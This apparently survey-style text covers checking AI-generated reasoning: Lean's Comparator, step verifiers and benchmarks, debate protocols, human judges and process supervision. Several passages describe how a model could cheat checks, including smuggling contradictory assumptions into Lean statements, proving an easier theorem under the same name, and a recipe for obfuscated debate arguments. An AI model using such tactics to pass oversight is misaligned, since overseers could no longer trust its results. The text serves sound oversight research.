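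People who want to understand a result need more than a certificate. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes finding the main idea of one OpenAI paper buried deep in the text and getting no understanding from the Lean proof. Certifying the formal proof also doesn't certify the prose version. The mathematician Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that formalizing another recent proof had made people confident in the theorem, but that work to connect the formal proof to the original argument had just begun.

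### Separating the statement from the proof

If the same untrusted model writes both the statement and the proof, it can change what the statement means. In a discussion among Lean users, Böving (2025) wanted people to check only the theorem statement and its definitions instead of reading thousands of lines of AI-generated code. Rute (2025) warned in a similar discussion that a model could exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable. It might, for example, slip in contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Every inference could then be valid, but the result would be worthless because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute added that such cases had been rare.

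Lean's *Comparator* addresses this with two files. Someone the user trusts writes the Challenge file, which contains the theorem and a placeholder where the proof should go. The solver writes the Solution file, which repeats the theorem and supplies a proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition used to state it, is the same in both files.
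3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof.
4. It passes the solution to the Lean kernel and, if the user wants, to a second, separately written kernel.

Step 2 prevents the solver from proving an easier theorem under the same name. Step 3 catches proofs that compile only because the solver added an axiom. A user who trusts the Challenge file can ignore the solution's length and style, but must still trust the sandbox and the kernel, or at least one of the two kernels if both run. The user must also not have compiled the solver's file beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the Challenge.

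The separation weakens when the solver has to supply part of the statement. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the solver must settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling in a blank and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to the entry. The intended entry is "true" or "false", but a solver can enter the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so according to the documentation, every such answer needs an additional check, possibly by a human.

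Zhang, Xiong and colleagues assign that kind of check to a second model. This reviewer checks whether the system has solved the right problem, while Comparator checks whether the proof is valid. They also translate physics problems into Lean, where the reviewer rejects statements that omit a physical law, leave out a value from a figure or assume the answer. The kernel checks every inference but not whether the statement captures the problem's meaning, so on that point the result is only as reliable as the reviewer.

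### Translating one step at a time

Most reasoning that an overseer wants to check is in ordinary language. A program can translate each step into logic and test it separately, but it then has to translate every line, not just the statement of the theorem.

In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model divides each step into the facts it uses, any unstated background knowledge and a new conclusion. Another model translates these parts into formal logic. A solver then tests whether the facts could be true and the conclusion false. If not, the conclusion follows from the facts. If a step scores badly, the first model writes a new step and continues from there. A language model judges whether the background knowledge is acceptable, so part of the check remains informal.

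On FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles in English, 76% of the steps by one Gemini 2.5 model initially failed verification. Rewriting the rejected steps reduced this to 28%. A step can fail because it is wrong, because the translation is bad or because the solver program can't decide, so these figures are not error rates. Verifying more steps did not always improve accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of exam-style reasoning questions, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%.

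### Small error rates and long solutions

When a person or a language model judges the steps directly, errors add up. Let *r* be the chance that the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step. If its errors are independent, a correct solution with *n* steps passes with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Steps | *r* = 1% | *r* = 0.1% | *r* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
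| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A verifier that accepts 99% of correct steps rejects most correct 200-step solutions. To accept 95% of those solutions, it must wrongly reject no more than about one correct step in 3,900. A correct kernel never rejects a correct step, so it can handle proofs of any length.

Suppose a 50-step solution has one wrong step, and the verifier misses wrong steps 20% of the time. With *r* at 1%, this solution passes 0.2 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 12% of the time, while a correct one passes 61% of the time, about five times as often. The ratio is the same at 200 steps, because the extra steps lower both chances equally. Passing is therefore as strong evidence of correctness for a long solution as for a short one, although a long solution is more likely to contain an error in the first place.

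An overseer can reduce false rejections by checking each rejected step again and rejecting it only if it fails both times. If the two checks are independent, *r* falls from 1% to 0.01%, and 98% of correct 200-step solutions pass. But the verifier now misses a wrong step 36% of the time instead of 20%. If the same model does both checks, its errors will probably repeat, and both effects will be smaller.

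The solver can instead replace only the rejected step, as in Balcan and colleagues' system. A false rejection then requires only one extra proposal, but the verifier has more chances to accept a wrong one. If half of the proposals are correct and the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 17% of accepted steps are wrong. Only one 50-step solution in 10,000 would be free of errors. For 95% of solutions to be error-free, the verifier could accept only about 0.1% of wrong proposals.

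### Checking olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models judge the steps of difficult informal proofs. They took 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Removing badly formatted responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling every step, about two and a half hours per solution, and judged 58% of the steps correct.

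The labels are strict. A step fails if it lacks sufficient justification or depends on an earlier mistake, even if it follows from the line before. Balcan and colleagues' definition does not specify whether a step that depends on an earlier mistake should fail.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. Their main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct items accepted and the share of incorrect items caught. A verifier that accepts everything therefore scores 0, while one that tosses a coin for each step scores 50. The table shows selected results for labelling every step and for finding the first error in a solution.

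| Verifier | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 12.9 | 7.5 |

GPT-5 was the best at both tasks. Skywork's small step scorer was the worst at labelling steps, and Llama was the worst at finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding first errors on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 here. The problems are harder, the solvers are stronger and the standard of justification is higher, so the fall has more than one cause. All of these verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better.

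Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. Judging from its scores, Llama accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only 10% of incorrect ones. Verifiers that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better at catching errors. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. This fits the earlier point about step size, since an olympiad proof can leave a lot of reasoning unstated between two lines.

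When gpt-oss-20B reasoned for longer, its score for labelling steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 short attempts made almost no difference.

The results also show that assuming errors are independent across steps can underestimate how often a verifier accepts correct solutions. Gemini's scores imply that it wrongly rejected about 12% of correct steps. If those errors were independent, a correct solution of average length, about nine steps, would pass only 31% of the time, but Gemini accepted at least 81% of the fully correct solutions. Its false rejections must have been concentrated in certain solutions, perhaps those with real errors elsewhere.

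### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. They had each of the three solvers check its own solutions. For each solution, they compared the *solve rate*, the share of steps that the human experts judged correct, with the *verification rate*, the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts'. The verification rate was higher for nearly every problem.

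This comparison sets a very low bar, because a verifier that accepts every step has a verification rate equal to the solve rate. It agrees with the experts on every correct step and disagrees on every incorrect one, so if six of ten steps are correct, both rates are 60%. Catching one error without rejecting any correct step would raise the verification rate to 70% and make checking look easier than solving. The solve rate also measures the share of a model's steps that are correct, not its ability to complete a proof.

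Whole solutions give a better comparison. Only 4 of the 72 solutions Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were fully correct. When it verified solutions from all three models, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 50% for chance. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected about 59% of the flawed ones. If Claude had relied on re-solving the problems, it would have rejected most of the correct solutions, so it must have judged at least some of them in another way.

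However, many of the flawed solutions were Claude's own, and their errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. Claude had much more trouble finding errors in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini, which were better solvers. The experts who provided the labels could also consult official solutions, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well anyone would judge an informal proof of a previously unsolved problem.

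## Errors that step-by-step checking misses

A student has to find every real number *x* with |*x* − 1| = 2*x* and hands in this solution:

1. If *x* is at least 1, then |*x* − 1| = *x* − 1.
2. So *x* − 1 = 2*x*, which gives *x* = −1.
3. But −1 is less than 1, so it doesn't count.
4. Hence the equation has no solution.

The student's algebra in solving |*x* − 1| = 2*x* is right, but the answer is wrong because the student never considered numbers below 1, where |*x* − 1| equals 1 − *x*. For those numbers, the equation becomes 1 − *x* = 2*x*, which gives *x* = 1/3. A verifier who re-solves the problem and gets 1/3 will reject the student's solution, while one who checks the algebra line by line may well accept it.

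Under Balcan and colleagues' definition, a perfect step-by-step verifier would reject line 4, because the earlier lines rule out only solutions of at least 1. To catch this, the verifier has to identify what must be true for line 4 to follow, in this case that the solver's cases cover every number the problem allows, and check whether the solver has shown it. No line claims that the cases are complete, so a verifier that checks only whether each line is true would not check this.

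### Four kinds of miss

| Miss | Example | What checking each line confirms | Question that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | The student solves the equation only for *x* ≥ 1 | The algebra for *x* ≥ 1 | Do the cases cover every *x*? |
| Unstated premise | A train goes out at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h, so it averages (60 + 40)/2 = 50 km/h | The arithmetic | Does the train spend equal time at each speed? (It doesn't, and the average is 48.) |
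| Misread problem | Asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, the solver leaves out multiples of both and gets 34 + 17 = 51 | The counts and the sum | Is this the question the problem asks? |
| Error that shows late | A medical argument makes an unsupported claim at step 2 and an obvious mistake at step 5 | Steps 3 and 4 | Which earlier step led to this mistake? |

**Omitted cases.** *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) separates two things a verifier might establish about a set of proposed answers. *Correctness* means that every proposed answer satisfies the problem's condition. *Completeness* means that every value satisfying the condition is among the proposed answers. If a student proposes no answers, correctness holds trivially and there is nothing to check by substitution.

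Yin built a system in which a language model splits a mathematics problem into parts and a program checks the results. One problem had two answers, 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. The program substituted 2, found that it worked and accepted it. In a run of 20 problems, a check that tested final answers at sample values accepted three wrong answers, each time because the sample didn't include the value that would have exposed the error. Denser sampling makes such misses rarer but can't rule them out.

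As a remedy, Yin proposes having a computer algebra program work out the full set of solutions and compare it with the solver's. This catches the missing 0, but it is a form of re-solving and works only on equations the program can solve. The full system got 16, 15 and 13 of the 20 problems right in three runs, while a language model working alone got all 20 every time. Yin attributes most of the variation to how the system's model split up the problems. This small study shows that checks can miss omitted cases, but not how often they do.

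Lean would reject the student's argument as a proof that the equation has no solution, because it leaves the case below 1 unproved. But Lean would accept a proof that there is no solution greater than or equal to 1, so someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

**Unstated premises.** In a test on fictional patients, Yin found a language model's diagnoses acceptable in eight of ten hard cases. In the other two, the model made a confident diagnosis on too little evidence, for instance without any laboratory results. In such a case, every statement about the symptoms can be correct even though the diagnosis depends on missing results. A simple rule that checked the patient's file for the necessary entries caught both failures and a third that a human reviewer had missed. After some adjustment, it raised no false alarms. The rule worked because someone had already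 listed what a diagnosis requires. Most arguments have no such list, so the verifier has to work out the missing premises.

**Misread problems.** *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks equations while a model writes its solution. It tests each completed equation numerically, in about 25 milliseconds. If the two sides disagree, the program deletes whatever the model has written since, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue. It tests each equation without using the problem or the earlier steps, so it would pass 34 + 17 = 51 in the counting problem and (60 + 40)/2 = 50 for the train, because both are correct arithmetic.

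On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, the system raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, with 6–7% more text. The best of them, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, went from 62.4% to 68.0%. All of the improvement came from solutions in which the program had found a false equation. The Qwen model still got 32% of its answers wrong, but the program did not miss the error in all of these, because a model can fail to repair an error that the program has pointed out.

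The same program might also wrongly flag the student's second line, *x* − 1 = 2*x*. This equation is a condition on *x*, not a claim about all numbers, but the program's filter for conditions mainly removes equations with different symbols on the two sides. At *x* = 5, the equation becomes 4 = 10. Unless another filter discarded the line for being too short, the program would interrupt a correct step and still miss the omitted case.

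A verifier can guard against misreadings by writing its own statement of the problem before reading the solution. If it reads the solver's restatement first, it may repeat the solver's mistake.

**Errors that show late.** *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument about why a ten-year-old boy with new-onset diabetes is losing the cells that make insulin. Step 2 commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 plausibly discuss genes and immune cells. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", but beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug. A verifier that checked the steps in order blamed step 5 rather than step 2.

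A perfect verifier would have stopped at step 2, because its claim doesn't follow from anything. Real verifiers accept plausible claims, so the step they reject may not be the one that needs fixing. If the solver rewrites only step 5, the new version still depends on step 2.

Wang and colleagues' method also looks backwards. It asks whether each step can support the next one, then rewrites the suspicious steps to see whether the inconsistency disappears. They tested it on 450 medical arguments, half of them with a planted error:

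| Model used as verifier | Planted error located, forward only | Planted error located, both directions | Correct arguments accepted, forward only | Correct arguments accepted, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 40% | 82% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29% | 38% | 80% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | 42% | 59% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | 88% | 87% |

Looking in both directions located more of the planted errors, though still fewer than half, and with three of the four models it also rejected noticeably more correct arguments. On school arithmetic problems the two methods' results were much closer, probably because a wrong number there usually leads to a visible problem soon afterward. In a separate arithmetic task with adjustable length, the backward look made no real difference on the shortest problems but raised the score from 47% to 57% on the longest.

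### A flaw that nobody can find

In each of these examples, someone who asks the right question can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments for which they knew of no such question.

Researchers have tested *debate*, a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. A debater supports its answer with several subclaims. The debate then moves to one disputed subclaim, which the debaters split up in the same way, and this repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge follows only one path through an argument that may be far too large to read, so the method needs an honest debater who can steer the debate towards the flaw.

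In trials with people as debaters and judges, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the opponent could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found the physics arguments in their trials harder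 to tell apart from honest ones.

They also give a recipe for building such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is strong enough to support the answer, probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to "prove" the answer. The debater can follow this recipe without knowing which assumptions are false, so an opponent can't draw that knowledge out.

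Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is false. If nobody has any idea which one, each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. An honest opponent can say only that any given step is almost certainly right, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a sound argument. Now suppose a judge who never makes mistakes checks steps at random, starting out undecided about whether the argument is sound or has one flaw.

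| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Chance that the argument is flawed, if every checked step was fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 47% |
| 500 | 50% | 33% |
| 950 | 95% | 5% |

After checking 100 steps and finding no errors, the judge knows hardly more than at the start about whether the argument is sound. A fallible judge is worse off. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps and catches a false step 80% of the time would reject, on average, ten steps in a sound 1,000-step argument and 10.8 in one of the same length with a single false step. Re-examining the rejected steps helps only if the judge can determine whether they are correct.

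An overseer could check all 1,000 steps, but splitting a claim in two 40 times produces about a trillion pieces. Barnes and Christiano point out that an overseer who can check every step doesn't need a debate and could run a checker over the written-out argument instead.

The chance that random checks will reach an error depends on the argument's structure as well as its length. If a 1,000-step argument can reach a wrong conclusion only when at least 200 of its steps are false, then whenever the conclusion is wrong, a random sample of 14 steps has a more than 95% chance of including a false one.

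### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded with a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer, while Bob, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice declares Bob's probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
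3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

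Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round.

In the thousand-step case, Alice might split her argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob is sure that there is one flaw but doesn't know where, so he gives each block a 10% chance of containing it. These numbers are consistent with his view that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction. She picks a block and splits it into ten parts, and Bob gives each part a 1% chance. In the next round, she splits one part into single steps, and he gives each step a 0.1% chance. The judge then checks one step and most likely finds it correct. Bob had given that step a 99.9% chance of being correct, so he was off by a tenth of a percentage point. To gain more, Alice would have to know where the flaw is.

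Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. Let *d* be the number of rounds and ρ a measure, explained below, of how delicate the argument is. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, then on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does,

Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

If Alice is dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward over many questions to

Alice's average reward ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

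Here η is a small allowance that Bob can shrink by computing more, so lying earns Alice almost nothing. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as she uses few subclaims per round. The amount he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The result for an honest Alice depends on *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps and one is changed at random, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being changed, but the conclusion is always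 overturned, so ρ is 1,000.

Alice has trouble defending a sound proof of that kind. Bob can give every step a 0.1% chance of being the flaw, exactly as he would against a dishonest argument, and Alice can gain very little from an error that small. The protocol therefore tends to reject true claims whose only supporting arguments are delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections in order to keep false claims out.

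Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post, and that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be right. Irving replied to another commenter that Bob must also know what Alice knows. If Alice is the stronger model, she may make arguments that Bob can't handle.

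Barnes was discussing the first version, whose main theorem turned out to contain an error. The July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability through each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims. The new definition doesn't strictly exclude long proofs, but their ρ is so high that the protocol saves almost nothing compared with checking every step.

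A later result, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this drawback is hard to avoid. In the paper's protocol, Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too delicate, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to pursue. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her when a majority actually don't, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

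In general, Bob catches a false claim in *d* rounds with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With 99 subclaims per round, three rounds and a ρ of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions then give him a 95% chance of catching the false claim, although the full argument has 970,299 final subclaims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

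Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* queries if it can only ask for human judgements and knows nothing about how those judgements are structured. For a proof that needs all of its steps, that is roughly one query per step. A proof checker can check every step of a formal proof, but human judges can't check every piece of an argument with a trillion pieces.

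Prover-estimator debate has had little practical testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both roles on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they should have supported. Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but their models had only one to eight billion parameters and struggled to break down a claim at all. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the training can fail, but it gives little evidence about how capable models would perform.

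### People as checkers

Many of these proposals end with a person judging a small claim, so they depend on how well people do that. When an argument is long, people have to judge its claims very reliably. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. They think this requirement is probably unreasonable.

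Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who had to judge a model's answers without expert knowledge. In the first study, 192 participants answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Before consulting it, they answered 55–56% of the questions correctly. After questioning it for as long as they liked, they reached 71%. The model was right on 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

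Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The second study came closer to checking written reasoning. In it, 106 participants read GPT-4's worked answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

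In the first study, participants were right in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong, and strong solvers' errors tend to be consistent.

They also reanalysed the more encouraging results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had outperformed both unaided people and the model. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the earlier success could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Someone who does this re-solves the questions they can and doesn't check the model's answers to the others.

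The questions had two choices, the models were older, and nobody had to find a faulty step in a proof. Mathematicians reading proofs have far more training, but they miss errors too. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe had recoloured two parts of a map at once without noticing that the two changes can interfere.

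### Adding an independent solution

A second solution helps most in catching omitted cases, unstated premises and misreadings, because a fresh solver may not repeat them. Suppose 60% of a solver's answers are right, and a step-by-step verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the overseer requires a second solver, who hasn't seen the first solution, to reach the same answer.

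| Second solver | Correct solutions accepted, as a share of all | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 8% | 88% |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent errors that match in 5% of cases | 45.6% | 0.08% | 99.8% |
| Right 80% of the time, but repeats one in five of the errors that passed the step check | 45.6% | 1.6% | 97% |
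| Right 2% of the time, with errors that match in 5% of cases | 1.1% | 0.4% | 74% |

In the third row, the second solver tends to forget the same cases as the first but still helps a good deal. In the last row, the second solver can't do the problem, and requiring agreement is worse than relying on the step check alone.

Rejecting every mismatch also discards correct solutions, so it is better to recheck when the answers disagree. If the second solver answers 1/3 and the student answered "no solution", the overseer can substitute 1/3 into the equation and get 2/3 on both sides. That refutes the student's answer, however unreliable the second solver is. Agreement on "no solution" is much weaker evidence, since both solvers may have overlooked the same numbers.

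The second attempt doesn't have to be a full solution either. At *x* = 0, the left side of the student's equation is larger than the right by 1, and at *x* = 1 it is smaller by 2. Both sides change without jumps, so they must be equal somewhere in between. A verifier who couldn't solve the equation would still know that it has a solution among the numbers the student never considered.

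## Process supervision when the overseer cannot solve the task

An error that a verifier misses in one solution gives one user a wrong result, but a solver trained on that verifier's judgements may learn to repeat the error. Process supervision trains solvers on judgements of individual steps, so it can serve as scalable oversight only if someone can produce good step labels for problems that the overseer cannot solve.

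### From Ought's proposal to 800,000 labels

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes an early case for process-based supervision. Developers tune an outcome-based system for its overall score, and its parts need not mean anything on their own. They trust a process-based system because they understand what each part does, much as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Ought gives two reasons to supervise process. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, yield no outcomes in time to train on. And a capable system trained to raise an outcome measure may eventually do so by corrupting the measurement. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that Holden Karnofsky took up Ought's argument and credited the idea mainly to Paul Christiano. The idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic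 optimization with non-myopic approval".

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems. They trained one version of their 70-billion-parameter model to imitate complete human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision. Another version generated its own solutions and learned from those with the right final answer. With majority voting, the two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time. But among solutions with the right answer, human labellers found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's. In one of these, the model correctly multiplied by two but gave the reason that "there are 2 days in a day".

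These rates are rough. The imitator's rate is 4.8% if an error counts only when both labellers marked it, and 18.0% if one labeller is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct. Its scores agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on for only 77%. They suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained a solver against this reward model instead of directly on final answers, the share of solutions that had a wrong step, among those with the right answer, fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

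Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition problems and a stronger model, GPT-4. Their 800,000 step labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For each of 500 test problems, they generated 1,860 solutions and had a reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting.

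The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained every small model on the same solutions, with labels from the large process reward model instead of humans. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver, and they graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. Their results show that step labels help a reward model find right answers, but not what happens when a solver learns to score well on that reward model.

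OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better. It added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

Even in mathematics, models learned to get right answers without step labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025, training on final answers alone had taken models from poor results to near the top of competitions such as the AIME within a year. Models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and called them correct. Interest in supervising reasoning has therefore shifted to tasks that have no short answer to compare with a reference.

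### When final answers carry too little information

*The Critical Horizon* gives a theoretical reason why outcomes may fail to teach good reasoning. Suppose a learner sees many solutions and knows only whether each ended correctly. An early mistake changes the odds of success, but each later step blurs the difference. If each step keeps at most a share η of the signal, a step *k* places before the end leaves a signal proportional to η^*k*. With *n* solutions and an initial signal of strength Δ², the learner can evaluate steps only within about

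log(*n*Δ²) / log(1/η)

places of the end. The paper's example is a semiconductor line with 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If η is 0.85, the horizon is 47 stages, so a 50-stage line needs at least one check along the way. If η is 0.90, it is 72 stages, and testing the finished wafers is enough. More data helps only slowly. With η at 0.85, doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by about four stages.

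Sampling many continuations from the same point doesn't solve this problem, because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.25, any number of continuations gives no more information than four independent ones.

The success of final-answer training doesn't contradict the theorem, because a solver can learn to reach right answers more often without learning which of its early steps were valid. The paper also cites other researchers' result that, under more standard assumptions about how well the data covers the possible situations, outcome and process supervision need broadly similar amounts of data. How much of the signal survives in a particular kind of reasoning is therefore an empirical question. The theorem concerns when a learner needs step labels, and it assumes those labels are correct.

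### Where step labels come from

The labellers in both early studies had an answer key. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution and had them mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers toward one method, but showed them the correct final answer, which could clear up the labellers' own misunderstandings.

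Lightman and colleagues also used the answer key to choose which solutions to label. They mostly picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. About 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. A labeller who can see that the answer is wrong knows there is an error to find. Neither study shows how well people label steps when nobody knows the answer.

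**Sampled continuations.** Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) replaced them with an automatic test. It defined a good step as one from which a second model, the completer, can still reach the correct answer. The completer continues the solution from the step eight times, and a program compares the resulting answers with the known one. The step is labeled 1 if any continuation is right and 0 if none is. (Another version uses the share of continuations that are right as the label.) A reward model trained on the 0-or-1 labels picked a right answer from 256 solutions per problem on 44.5% of competition problems, compared with 40.4% for one trained on final answers.

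In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a binary search to reduce the computation the test requires. Their program runs continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If one succeeds, the program searches for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It then splits that half and repeats the test. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution takes 32 continuations instead of 128. They collected 1.5 million labels this way.

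A false step can get a good label. Step 2 of Solution A to the counting problem wrongly puts the number of multiples of 3 at 34, but it would get a good label if a completer then put the number of multiples of 6 at 17, as the original solver did, and reached the known answer of 67. A correct step can also get a bad label if the completer is too weak to finish, so the step labels have the same ability ceiling as re-solving. If the completer succeeds from a correct step half the time, at least one of eight continuations is right 99.6% of the time. If it succeeds 5% of the time, only 34% of correct steps get a good label, and at 2% only 15% do.

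Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared step scorers on ProcessBench and found that the source of the labels mattered most on hard problems. The first two scorers in the table were trained on the same 860,000 solutions.

| Source of labels | Grade school: first error found | Grade school: sound solutions accepted | Olympiad (Omni-MATH): first error found | Olympiad (Omni-MATH): sound solutions accepted |
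|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 62% | 91% | 12% | 54% |
| A model judging each step | 44% | 99% | 22% | 95% |
| People (PRM800K) | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |

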